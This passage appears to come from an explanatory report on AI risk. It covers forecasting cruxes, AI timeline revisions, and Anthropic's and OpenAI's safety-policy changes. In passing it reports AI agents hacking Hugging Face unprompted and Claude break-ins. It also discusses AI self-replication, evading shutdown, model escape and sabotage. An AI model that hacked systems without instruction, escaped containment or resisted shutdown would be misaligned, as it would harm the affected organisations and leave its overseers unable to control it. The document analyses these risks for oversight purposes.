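The companies could also remove or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and says that several interesting details were removed this way. It admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Its work depends on good relations with them. METR stands by its conclusions, but says that the pilot "was not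 designed to provide robust accountability".

Later terms have varied. OpenAI could remove private information from the Hugging Face investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claims in October. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, though it removed nothing. For METR's investigation of the four Claude break-ins, Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight weeks, to provide access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to let its employees share confidential information.

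METR tentatively planned to repeat the Frontier Risk Report in late 2026. On 5 December, its home page featured a proposal for telling the public more about the risk of losing control of AI, but no second report. The published report describes agents from February and March, before OpenAI's agents had sent their first message.

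## Indicators chosen by forecasters

Most people who name a warning sign don't say how much it should change anyone's mind. Forecasters can do this with a conditional forecast, the probability of one event if another happens. For example, someone might estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 if testers find, by 2030, that it can copy itself and resist shutdown. A question is a crux if its answer would change the beliefs of people who disagree.

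### What a crux is worth

Suppose Ana puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and the chance that a certain indicator appears at 30%. If it appears, she says, she will raise her estimate to 45%. This also commits her to an estimate for the case where it doesn't appear, because her present 20% must be the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × *x* = 20%.

So *x*, her probability if the indicator does not appear, is about 9.3%. If she instead stayed at 20% in that case, her average would be 27.5%, which should already be her current estimate. An indicator that can only raise concern is therefore incoherent, as with Wood's canaries.

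The indicator's usefulness to Ana depends on how much she expects it to change her estimate. There is a 30% chance that her estimate will rise by 25 points and a 70% chance that it will fall by about 10.7, so she expects an average change of 15 points in either direction. A more dramatic sign may be much less useful. One that would raise her estimate to 90%, but had only a 1% chance of appearing, would give an average change of just 1.4 points.

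Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, use a logarithmic version of this measure. They think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If *p* is the present estimate, *c* is the chance of a yes, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the estimates after a yes and a no, the value of the question is

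*c* × D(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*p*₀, *p*),

where D(*a*, *p*) = *a* log(*a*/*p*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*)). They then compare this with the value of an infallible crystal ball that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. Ana's indicator would be worth about 15.5% of the crystal ball.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts) and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

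The median estimate moved from 0.1% to 0.12% among sceptics and from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, reading, arguing online and meeting in pairs on video calls. The arguments contributed little even to this small convergence, because three of the six concerned people who lowered their estimates credited the reaction of policymakers and the public to AI risk that spring. Both groups could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

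One sceptic discovered Ana's rule independently. This person's forecast started at one in 100 million. The sceptic said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance of changing it within seven years, almost certainly upwards, then realised that it might already be too low and raised it tenfold. A forecast that close to zero has almost no room to fall, so nothing could balance the expected rises. The rule also limits how much sceptics can expect to learn. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to it ever reaching 1%.

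The participants and the institute suggested about 250 cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and asked for longer forecasts on four. The table gives the median answers to some of the questions that resolve by 2030. "Risk" means the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Question | Chance of yes: concerned | Chance of yes: sceptics | Risk if yes: concerned | Risk if yes: sceptics |
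|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
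| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% | 0.2% |
| AI causes two disasters within three years, the second much larger | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |

The METR question was expected to narrow the gap between the groups more than any other question, but only by about 5%. The estimates of two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, show why. Blake put the risk at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR finds the abilities, Yael's estimate will rise to 30.5% and Blake's will hardly change, so the gap will widen to about 30.3 points. If METR doesn't find them by the end of 2030, Yael's estimate will fall to 19.4% and the gap will narrow to 19.2 points.

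Yael thought a yes was 31.5% likely. By her figures, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because she can't expect the answer to lower her estimate on average. Blake thought a yes was only 15% likely, which makes the expected gap about 20.9 points. The institute used a compromise probability of about 22%, which gives a gap of roughly 21.7 points. The expected convergence therefore comes entirely from Blake's belief that Yael will turn out to be too worried.

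The groups also wanted different evidence. Of the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for the concerned group was whether the alignment researchers would change their minds, and for the sceptics it was whether superforecasters would. The median sceptic would not have changed their estimate if the alignment researchers had changed their minds. Both groups considered some popular indicators uninformative, such as whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year. But at least half the participants in each group had a question that was 5–10% as informative to them as knowing the eventual outcome for certain, so the best questions for individuals were more informative than the best questions for the groups.

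### Answers so far

The mathematics question was answered in 2026, when AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems on the question's list. The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group did, but neither group expected it to matter much. The median concerned participant even expected to become slightly less worried. But progress in mathematics was an important reason Patel changed his mind in November. This doesn't contradict the participants, because he was forecasting when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would kill everyone. Still, people may be poor at predicting what will change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues note that concerned participants often didn't expect new policies to change their estimates much, yet some lowered them substantially during the project because of political attention to AI.

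The answer to the question about disabling a power-seeking AI could depend on how one phrase is read. The question's list of qualifying behaviours includes hacking without being instructed to, which OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards, but a pause may not count as an attempt to "disable or destroy" a system. The median concerned participant's forecast would be 30% if the answer were yes and about 18% if it were no, so a dispute over the phrase could change the forecast by about 12 points.

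METR has not answered yes to its own question. A yes requires evidence that AI can evade deactivation, and in its May report METR judged that a large rogue deployment could not survive a determined effort to shut it down.

The five alignment researchers include Paul Christiano, who warned in November of a takeover within a year, and Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Unless Christiano or Soares becomes much less worried by 2030, the other three would all have to halve their estimates for the answer to be yes. This is moderately bad news by the concerned group's own standard, since a no would leave its median at about 32%.

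*AI forecasting in 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes comparisons in which AI did not yet forecast as well as the best people. Bots scored below professional forecasters in each of four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and professionals still led individual bots on a 2026 leaderboard. Some papers report that AI has caught up, but they tested it on questions whose answers were already known, and information about those answers can leak into the test.

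Most of the questions don't close until 2030, but the 22 participants' views after 2026 would show sooner whether people change their minds in the way they said they would. The concerned group's answers on the two disasters suggest that some wouldn't. In ten-minute forecasts, the group's median risk after such disasters was 37%. When participants spent about an hour on the question, the median fell to 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some may have given lower estimates because they expected the disasters to provoke a strong response. But the disasters are not yet a reliable indicator, because they nearly doubled the group's estimate in the quick forecasts and lowered it in the longer ones.

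### Better questions from interviews

The institute also looked for cruxes by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters one at a time (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). The interviewers asked each person which plausible events would significantly change their estimate of the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They could then ask what would matter after each event, so the answers formed a tree. The researchers wrote 75 questions from the interviews, and eight superforecasters judged how informative the questions were.

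For comparison, the superforecasters also rated the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). This is encouraging, but only eight people made the ratings, and the popular questions were a weak comparison because people often forecast events that interest them, whether or not those events bear on the risk of extinction.

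The most informative question in the comparison asked whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and people would fail to respond effectively. Its answer was 6.3% as informative as knowing the final outcome in advance, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. However, the measure ignores whether an answer arrives in time to act on, and this question is a poor early warning. The second most informative question is a better one. It asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something such as freeze the assets of 1% of a country's people for over a year, or keep 5% of its voting-age citizens out of a national election.

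Superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm like these, while experts gave more weight to whether AI was aligned and how capable it was. Since August 2024, anyone has been able to use *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the public forecasting site Metaculus, to forecast four of the most informative questions and the probability of extinction conditional on each.

A single survey can't show whether people update their forecasts. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed. The institute revised its account of one question after readers noticed that it had misdescribed what panellists were predicting. The question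 asked them to predict other people's judgements, and predicting that 30% of experts will call progress rapid is different from giving rapid progress a 30% chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the institute used the panel's fourth round to ask how AI would affect AI research, because some experts expect this to cause an explosion in capabilities. In the eighth round, the institute repeated a question for the first time. The question came from the opening round and was about AI's effect on society by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* adds that panellists also forecast METR's time horizons, so METR's later measurements can show which group was more accurate.

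The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the ninth round included questions on the probability of a catastrophe from any source that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and on the probability of one that AI directly causes. These two questions are a useful check on coherence, because the second probability should never be higher than the first. The round also included a question on when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, which is much easier to observe than a loss of control.

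### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The best-known recent change of forecast came from the AI Futures Project. When the group published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, 2027 was their most likely year for its arrival, though their median dates were somewhat later. They have since moved their dates both earlier and later.

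| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI automates all coding | About 3 to 5 years later than in the group's previous model |
| April 2026 | AI automates coding well enough that a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
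| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors think it likely in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast later, largely because of lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate all coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed part of that delay. Revisions in both directions are reassuring, because repeated revisions in one direction would suggest that the forecasters were failing to account for changes they could predict.

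The group had also changed its indicator before the November revision. It used to estimate when AI would automate coding by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knew how long a time horizon AI would need to automate coding, or whether any finite one would be enough. They came to prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They extrapolate the uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help.

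Suppose AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, and the excess over 1 doubles every six months. This uplift will be 2 after six months, 3 after a year, 5 after 18 months and 9 after two years. If two forecasters disagree about whether full automation corresponds to an uplift of 5 or 9, their dates differ by only six months. If they instead disagreed about whether it required a time horizon of one month or ten years, and time horizons doubled every four months, their dates would be more than two years apart. A forecast based on uplift is therefore less sensitive to a guess about the endpoint, provided the trend continues and someone can measure it.

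METR's November report on Anthropic gave a closely related measurement, an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo, who had previously predicted the fastest progress of the group, had not expected such a speed-up so soon.

The calculation depends on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the guess applied to October 2026, and that METR thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's yearly gain on the index rose from about 15 points to about 29. If the 80% is right, METR's confidence interval for the overall pace implies that AI's contribution was between 1.4 and 2.4 times. The lower figure would considerably weaken the case for 2027.

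Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the news was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would undermine the main conclusions. The other revisions that followed METR's report are not separate evidence, because a mistake in METR's estimate would affect them all.

### Dates that could prove someone wrong

The new forecast gives a date for a superhuman AI researcher, but that milestone is hard to observe. It is reached, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than have the world's best human researchers without AI. No company will face that choice. An outsider could survey research managers anonymously about which they would choose, or run a trial in which AI and a human team work separately on the same problems, but the forecasters and their critics would need to agree on the test beforehand.

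The forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is sensible, since the forecast is about what technology allows and not what governments will do. But if the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, someone could blame any pause, such as OpenAI's in August. That excuse would be much harder to make if the forecast specified how long a pause must last, and how many companies must join it, to count as substantial.

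Ege Erdil's forecast is a useful comparison because it overlaps with Kokotajlo's. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he still gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 about a 20% chance, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. A reader who starts by giving the two forecasts equal weight should give Kokotajlo's at least 71% of the weight if the explosion happens by then (0.5 ÷ 0.7), and Erdil's at least 62% if it doesn't (0.8 ÷ 1.3). If no explosion happens before 2029, that would therefore favour Erdil's forecast without refuting Kokotajlo's.

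Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" has an earlier deadline, early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the forecast possible to score. It relied partly on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which describes an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Such an AI could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. The theorems are easy to check, but critics could argue about the novels for years. Redwood put the chance of such an AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Christiano's takeover warning has a clear deadline, but nobody can score its accuracy because it calls the risk "meaningful" without giving a number.

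### Agreeing about the results but not the risk

Scoring these forecasts may do less than people hope to settle the disagreement about extinction. In a larger tournament that the institute ran in 2022, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI but disagreed about extinction. The 2023 groups even agreed about some distant developments. For example, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking.

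The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 and 2450 respectively. Their median probabilities of at least one terrible outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, were much closer, at 40% and 30%. The sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Benchmark results before 2030 will not settle whether that is the right way to think about AI.

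People can also agree that something happened and draw opposite conclusions. The institute asked participants how the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said it would rise, eight said it would fall, and four said it would stay the same. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show how powerful AI had become.

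The objection is therefore largely right about any single result. Several results together could narrow the disagreement more, but the institute did not ask for forecasts conditional on combinations of answers. If five cruxes each closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close only about 23% of the original gap.

If nothing that happens before 2030 would change a sceptic's estimate much, the sceptic can't offer a few quiet years as strong evidence of safety. Similarly, a pessimist who would be just as worried without the latest incident can't use it to persuade anyone. Agreement on the risk may also matter less for policy than it seems. One sceptic thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance. That goes too far for very expensive measures, such as a decades-long ban, but either figure would justify a lot of testing.

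Near-term results can also show whose judgement to trust. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, so the experts were closer, though both groups expected it too late. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI then achieved. This is a reason to give less weight to superforecasters' views on the pace of AI. It is a weaker reason to discount their views on extinction, because most research on forecasting skill covers events no more than two years away.

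The METR question is more directly about the danger, and the two groups' short-term forecasts did differ on it. The concerned group's median was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%. If METR or a similar group answers yes by the end of 2030, the concerned group will have given that result 25 times the probability the sceptics did, and the median sceptic has said that their own estimate of the risk would rise tenfold. If the answer is no, the sceptics will have given that result only 1.3 times the probability the concerned group did.

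## When a threshold is changed

The forecasters' questions will be worth scoring in 2030 because nobody can reword them before then, but an AI company can change its thresholds whenever it likes. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some changes are reasonable, since the first thresholds were educated guesses. But a company can also move a threshold because one of its models is about to cross it, and the announcement may look the same in both cases.

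### Five tests of a revision

Suppose Larch's maker had promised to withhold any model that shut down the replica grid in more than a quarter of its attempts. Larch succeeds in six of twenty, or 30%. The engineers then notice that the replica runs control software that real utilities replaced years ago, and the company raises the limit to 40%. It may have corrected a real mistake. Or the engineers may have looked for a mistake only because they disliked the score, and would not have looked if Larch had succeeded four times. Outsiders can't see motives, but they can ask five questions:

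1. Did the company announce the change before it had the result?
2. Does its reason hold whatever the result is?
3. Does it still publish the verdict under the old wording?
4. Would the same reasoning have led it to tighten the rule if the facts had pointed the other way?
5. Can outsiders check the new wording at least as easily as the old?

A company that changes a threshold before it has a result can't have fitted the threshold to that result, as Mayo's Texan does when he shoots first and then draws a bull's-eye around the holes. But developers watch a model improve for months, so they often know roughly how it will score. A change announced a week before a release therefore deserves less credit than one announced a year before.

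The replica's old software is a flaw whether Larch succeeds in 10% of its attempts or 90%, but the downside of withholding Larch is a reason to raise the limit only if Larch exceeds it.

The easiest safeguard is to also publish the verdict under the old threshold. This takes one sentence, such as "Larch is over our January limit and under our April one," and readers who reject the corrected threshold can still use the old one.

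A company that raises the limit because the software in the replica was weak should also treat unusually strong software as a reason to lower it. A long record of revisions makes it easier to judge whether the company does this. If honest corrections were equally likely to loosen or tighten a rule, six loosenings in a row would happen one time in 64. Judging a company by that calculation is too harsh if it deliberately started with strict placeholders, but such a company can call them placeholders from the start.

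Replacing "40% of attempts" with "a significant share of attempts" might describe the danger better, but would make it much harder to catch the company breaking its promise.

A change can fail several of these tests and still be right. If the replica was faulty, it was faulty no matter when someone noticed. But when a change fails the tests, outsiders have to take the company's word that it was right.

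### Nine versions of one policy

The table summarises the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Self-replication leads to more tests, not automatically to stronger safeguards; full tests every six months instead of three; new threshold for AI research | Mostly looser |
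| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No pause commitment; new risk reports and safety roadmap | Looser on safeguards, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A doubling of progress means capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Narrower threshold |
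| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of help with novel weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI's help counts only if overall progress accelerates; the company must disclose that it has redacted something | Mixed |

The October 2024 change to the self-replication threshold does well on most of the tests. Anthropic had originally required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate and adapt autonomously. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more, and now thought that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require those safeguards. It measured the ability partly with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. More than a year later, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, so Anthropic probably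 didn't make the change to avoid a result it already had.

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that it fell short of the first version of its policy. It finished one round of tests three days late and ran some tests without basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one field, it did not design the tests to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold gap in scale between the tested model and a dangerous one.

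The second version was harder to check, however. Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold, and dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside comparison of the two versions, notes that the first was about "containment", which was meant to cover a model's escape as well as theft of its weights, whereas the second was only about security. That omission looks more important since the break-outs of 2026.

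### Eight days before the safeguards were due

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company called a minor revision, took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Before the revision, the ASL-3 security standard did not require protection against the most sophisticated spies, employees compromised by a state. Version 2.2 extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

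Anthropic argued that the danger from amateur weapon-makers comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak is more likely than theft to make this possible. Few employees would be able to steal the weights. For automated research, Anthropic worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which does not require theft either.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that the change might not be minor. The exclusion covered employees with access to systems that process model weights, and outsiders did not know how many employees that was. If most technical staff had this access, the company had given up a large part of the standard. He also pointed out that criminals often break into companies by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own staff may not be able to stop outsiders.

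The change came before the release, but Anthropic had said in February that its next model would quite possibly need ASL-3. It must have known by May that the standard was about to apply. Its stated reason would hold however well the security work was going, which is in its favour. But Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January, has since said that some staff took the old standard to require protecting the weights even from engineers with authorised access, and that this was unrealistic in the time available. If that influenced the decision, Anthropic changed the standard partly because it could not meet it. Greenblatt's suspicion would then be partly right, even if the argument about jailbreaks is sound.

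It would have been most useful for Anthropic to also say whether its security met the old standard. It has since used the reasoning to argue for a stricter standard, but only as advice to the industry. Anthropic now recommends that once AI automates research, developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the most access could not cause a catastrophe. It wants restrictions on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

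Six weeks earlier, on 31 March, version 2.1 had removed another obligation. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it would have had to define the ASL-4 tests by the time it developed its first ASL-3 model. Anthropic's stated reason for the change was that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, but this was already true when it made the promise.

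### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The commitment had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

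Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no general commitment to pause. Anthropic promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, publish a risk report every three to six months, and maintain a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments". It would still delay a model capable of automating research if it could not yet show that the risk was contained and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. It would also delay the model if it had strong evidence that all its competitors at that capability level had contained the risk, and it had not matched them.

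Anthropic's main reason is that if one careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also thinks protecting a model's weights from the best-resourced states would have required a pause of perhaps several years. He doubts the public would have taken the pause as proof of danger, because the evidence would probably still have been ambiguous. Nine months after applying ASL-3, for example, Anthropic could not show convincingly that the biological risk was high or that it was low.

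He also worried about the old policy's effect on the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold would have been so burdensome that he felt enormous pressure to find that it had not, which is another example of Goodhart's law. He doesn't think the company gave in to that pressure.

This defence could excuse dropping almost any promise that was about to become hard to keep. Anthropic knew about competition in 2023, and the old exception already covered it. Karnofsky prefers an open revision to invoking an exception at the last moment, because he thinks a last-minute exception would teach other companies that such promises last only until they are inconvenient. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025, which suggests that no result from 2026 caused it.

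The timing looked less reassuring to outsiders. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for doing the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it removed that threshold and kept only the higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of progress. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of misalignment if a model crossed the lower threshold. By August many of its engineers were saying that AI might replace junior staff within months, so the obligation could soon have applied.

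The new policy is only partly symmetrical. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if others did less, but now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do more or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that is no more burdensome to adopt, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Companies reveal little about their safeguards, so a rule that requires "strong evidence" about competitors will seldom force anyone to do more.

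In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points out that the two situations in which Anthropic would delay don't include the most likely one, where a close rival has weaker protections. He presumes that Anthropic would then go ahead. He objects most to the standard that replaced fixed safeguards, a "strong argument" for safety, because in practice Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. He also fears that a company with no commitment to pause won't maintain its ability to do so. But he approves of the advice on insiders, the new category for sabotage by AI, and the rule that Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve a risk report if the company relies heavily on the claim that others would create the danger anyway.

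Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. They value the risk reports because these cover internal models and explain why the company decided to proceed. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions. They would have liked it to promise a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's goals, or to get the board's approval before deploying models above a certain level.

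The roadmap at least has dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of each goal that the company has completed or substantially changed. In February, for instance, Anthropic set a goal to find jailbreaks, by 1 January 2027, at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. It declared the goal met on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. If Anthropic kept a similar archive of verdicts under old thresholds, it would pass the third test every time.

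### What counts as a doubling

Version 3.0 set the remaining research threshold at a model that could fit two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI's overall capabilities. The choice of reading could affect whether the threshold had already been met, because the median employee in Anthropic's February survey reported twice the productivity. But progress was the more natural reading, and it is the better measure of the danger regardless of the survey's results.

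The July revision is harder to defend. It concerns a case where progress looks steady but would have been far slower without AI. Suppose a shortage of computing power would have halved the pace of progress, but AI's help doubles it, so progress continues at its normal rate. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the two effects might go on cancelling out. But if new data centres ended the shortage and AI's help stayed the same, the pace could double within months, and the company would have had the dangerous ability all along.

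By July the baseline had also become less fixed. To meet the threshold, progress must now be at least twice the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, and at least twice the rate it would expect without such help. If it expected larger computing budgets alone to raise the pace to 1.3 times the old record, the threshold would rise to 2.6 times that record. This makes some sense, since the threshold is meant to detect automation. But the policy has a separate test for whether automation is a plausible cause, and outsiders cannot check what Anthropic would have expected.

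Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date of the August risk report. In that report, Anthropic privately estimated its acceleration at just under two. The report does include a section on how the thresholds had changed. The May revision of the threshold for novel weapons looks less convenient for the company. Anthropic raised the amount of help required, from "significantly" helping a team to replacing a scarce specialist, but lowered the damage required, from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it. It also explained its terms in more detail.

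Anthropic's disclosure in November that it had met the research threshold weakens the suspicion that it was rewording the threshold to avoid ever admitting this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two amendments to the company's investor prospectus. In the first, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second, on 10 November, it said that it had done so, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The July wording allowed this because it covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

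This somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that a company will be more candid if candour does it less harm, but it is only one case, and METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled would have made a denial awkward. The announcement also leaves a loophole. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that crosses the research threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but no particular model has, someone could argue that the rule doesn't apply yet.

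Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company therefore held models back nine months after giving up its commitment to do so, but a pause in releases does not stop development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for slowing down instead.

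### OpenAI stops grading persuasion

OpenAI made a comparable change on 15 April 2025, when it dropped persuasion from its framework. Under the original version, from December 2023, it had graded models on persuasion as well as on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and had rated several models "Medium" on persuasion. OpenAI decided to reserve the framework for severe harms that it could measure, and to deal with persuasion through other rules, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning.

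That reason does not depend on how persuasive any model is, and the same criteria could also lead OpenAI to add categories. The change does worse on the other tests. OpenAI released its model o3 the next day without a persuasion rating, so readers could not see whether the rating would have stayed at Medium. OpenAI also did not replace the old threshold, so readers have no new one to check models against. OpenAI may have been right that persuasion is unlikely to kill thousands of people, but it could have kept publishing the rating without tying any safeguards to it.

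In the same revision, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to say so publicly if it did, which is a better rule than the one it followed for persuasion.

### Who else gets to look

Several laws and agreements now make such changes more visible or bring in outsiders. The table describes the state laws as enacted.

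| Rule | What companies must do | What it leaves to them |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework with thresholds, follow it, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days | Where to set the thresholds and when to move them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same from January 2027, with serious incidents reported to the state within 72 hours | The same |
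| EU code of practice | Log how and why the framework changed, with a date and version number; send it to the EU's AI Office; use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Where to set the risk tiers, and whether to sign the code |
| White House accord | Set up internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the board | Whether to take part, since the accord is voluntary |

SB 53 would have made Anthropic's 2025 changes easier to notice, but it allows disclosure up to 30 days after a change, which is too late for anyone to object beforehand. Anthropic's own rule is a little better because it requires the company to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect. The European code requires reasons for a change, which helps with the second test, but the public may see only a summary of the framework. None of these rules requires a long notice period.

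California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that loosens its framework also reduces what the state can enforce. Mowshowitz wonders whether Anthropic set "goals" instead of commitments partly to avoid violating SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Anthropic also keeps a separate framework for its legal duties, so a change to its better-known policy may not need a legal justification.

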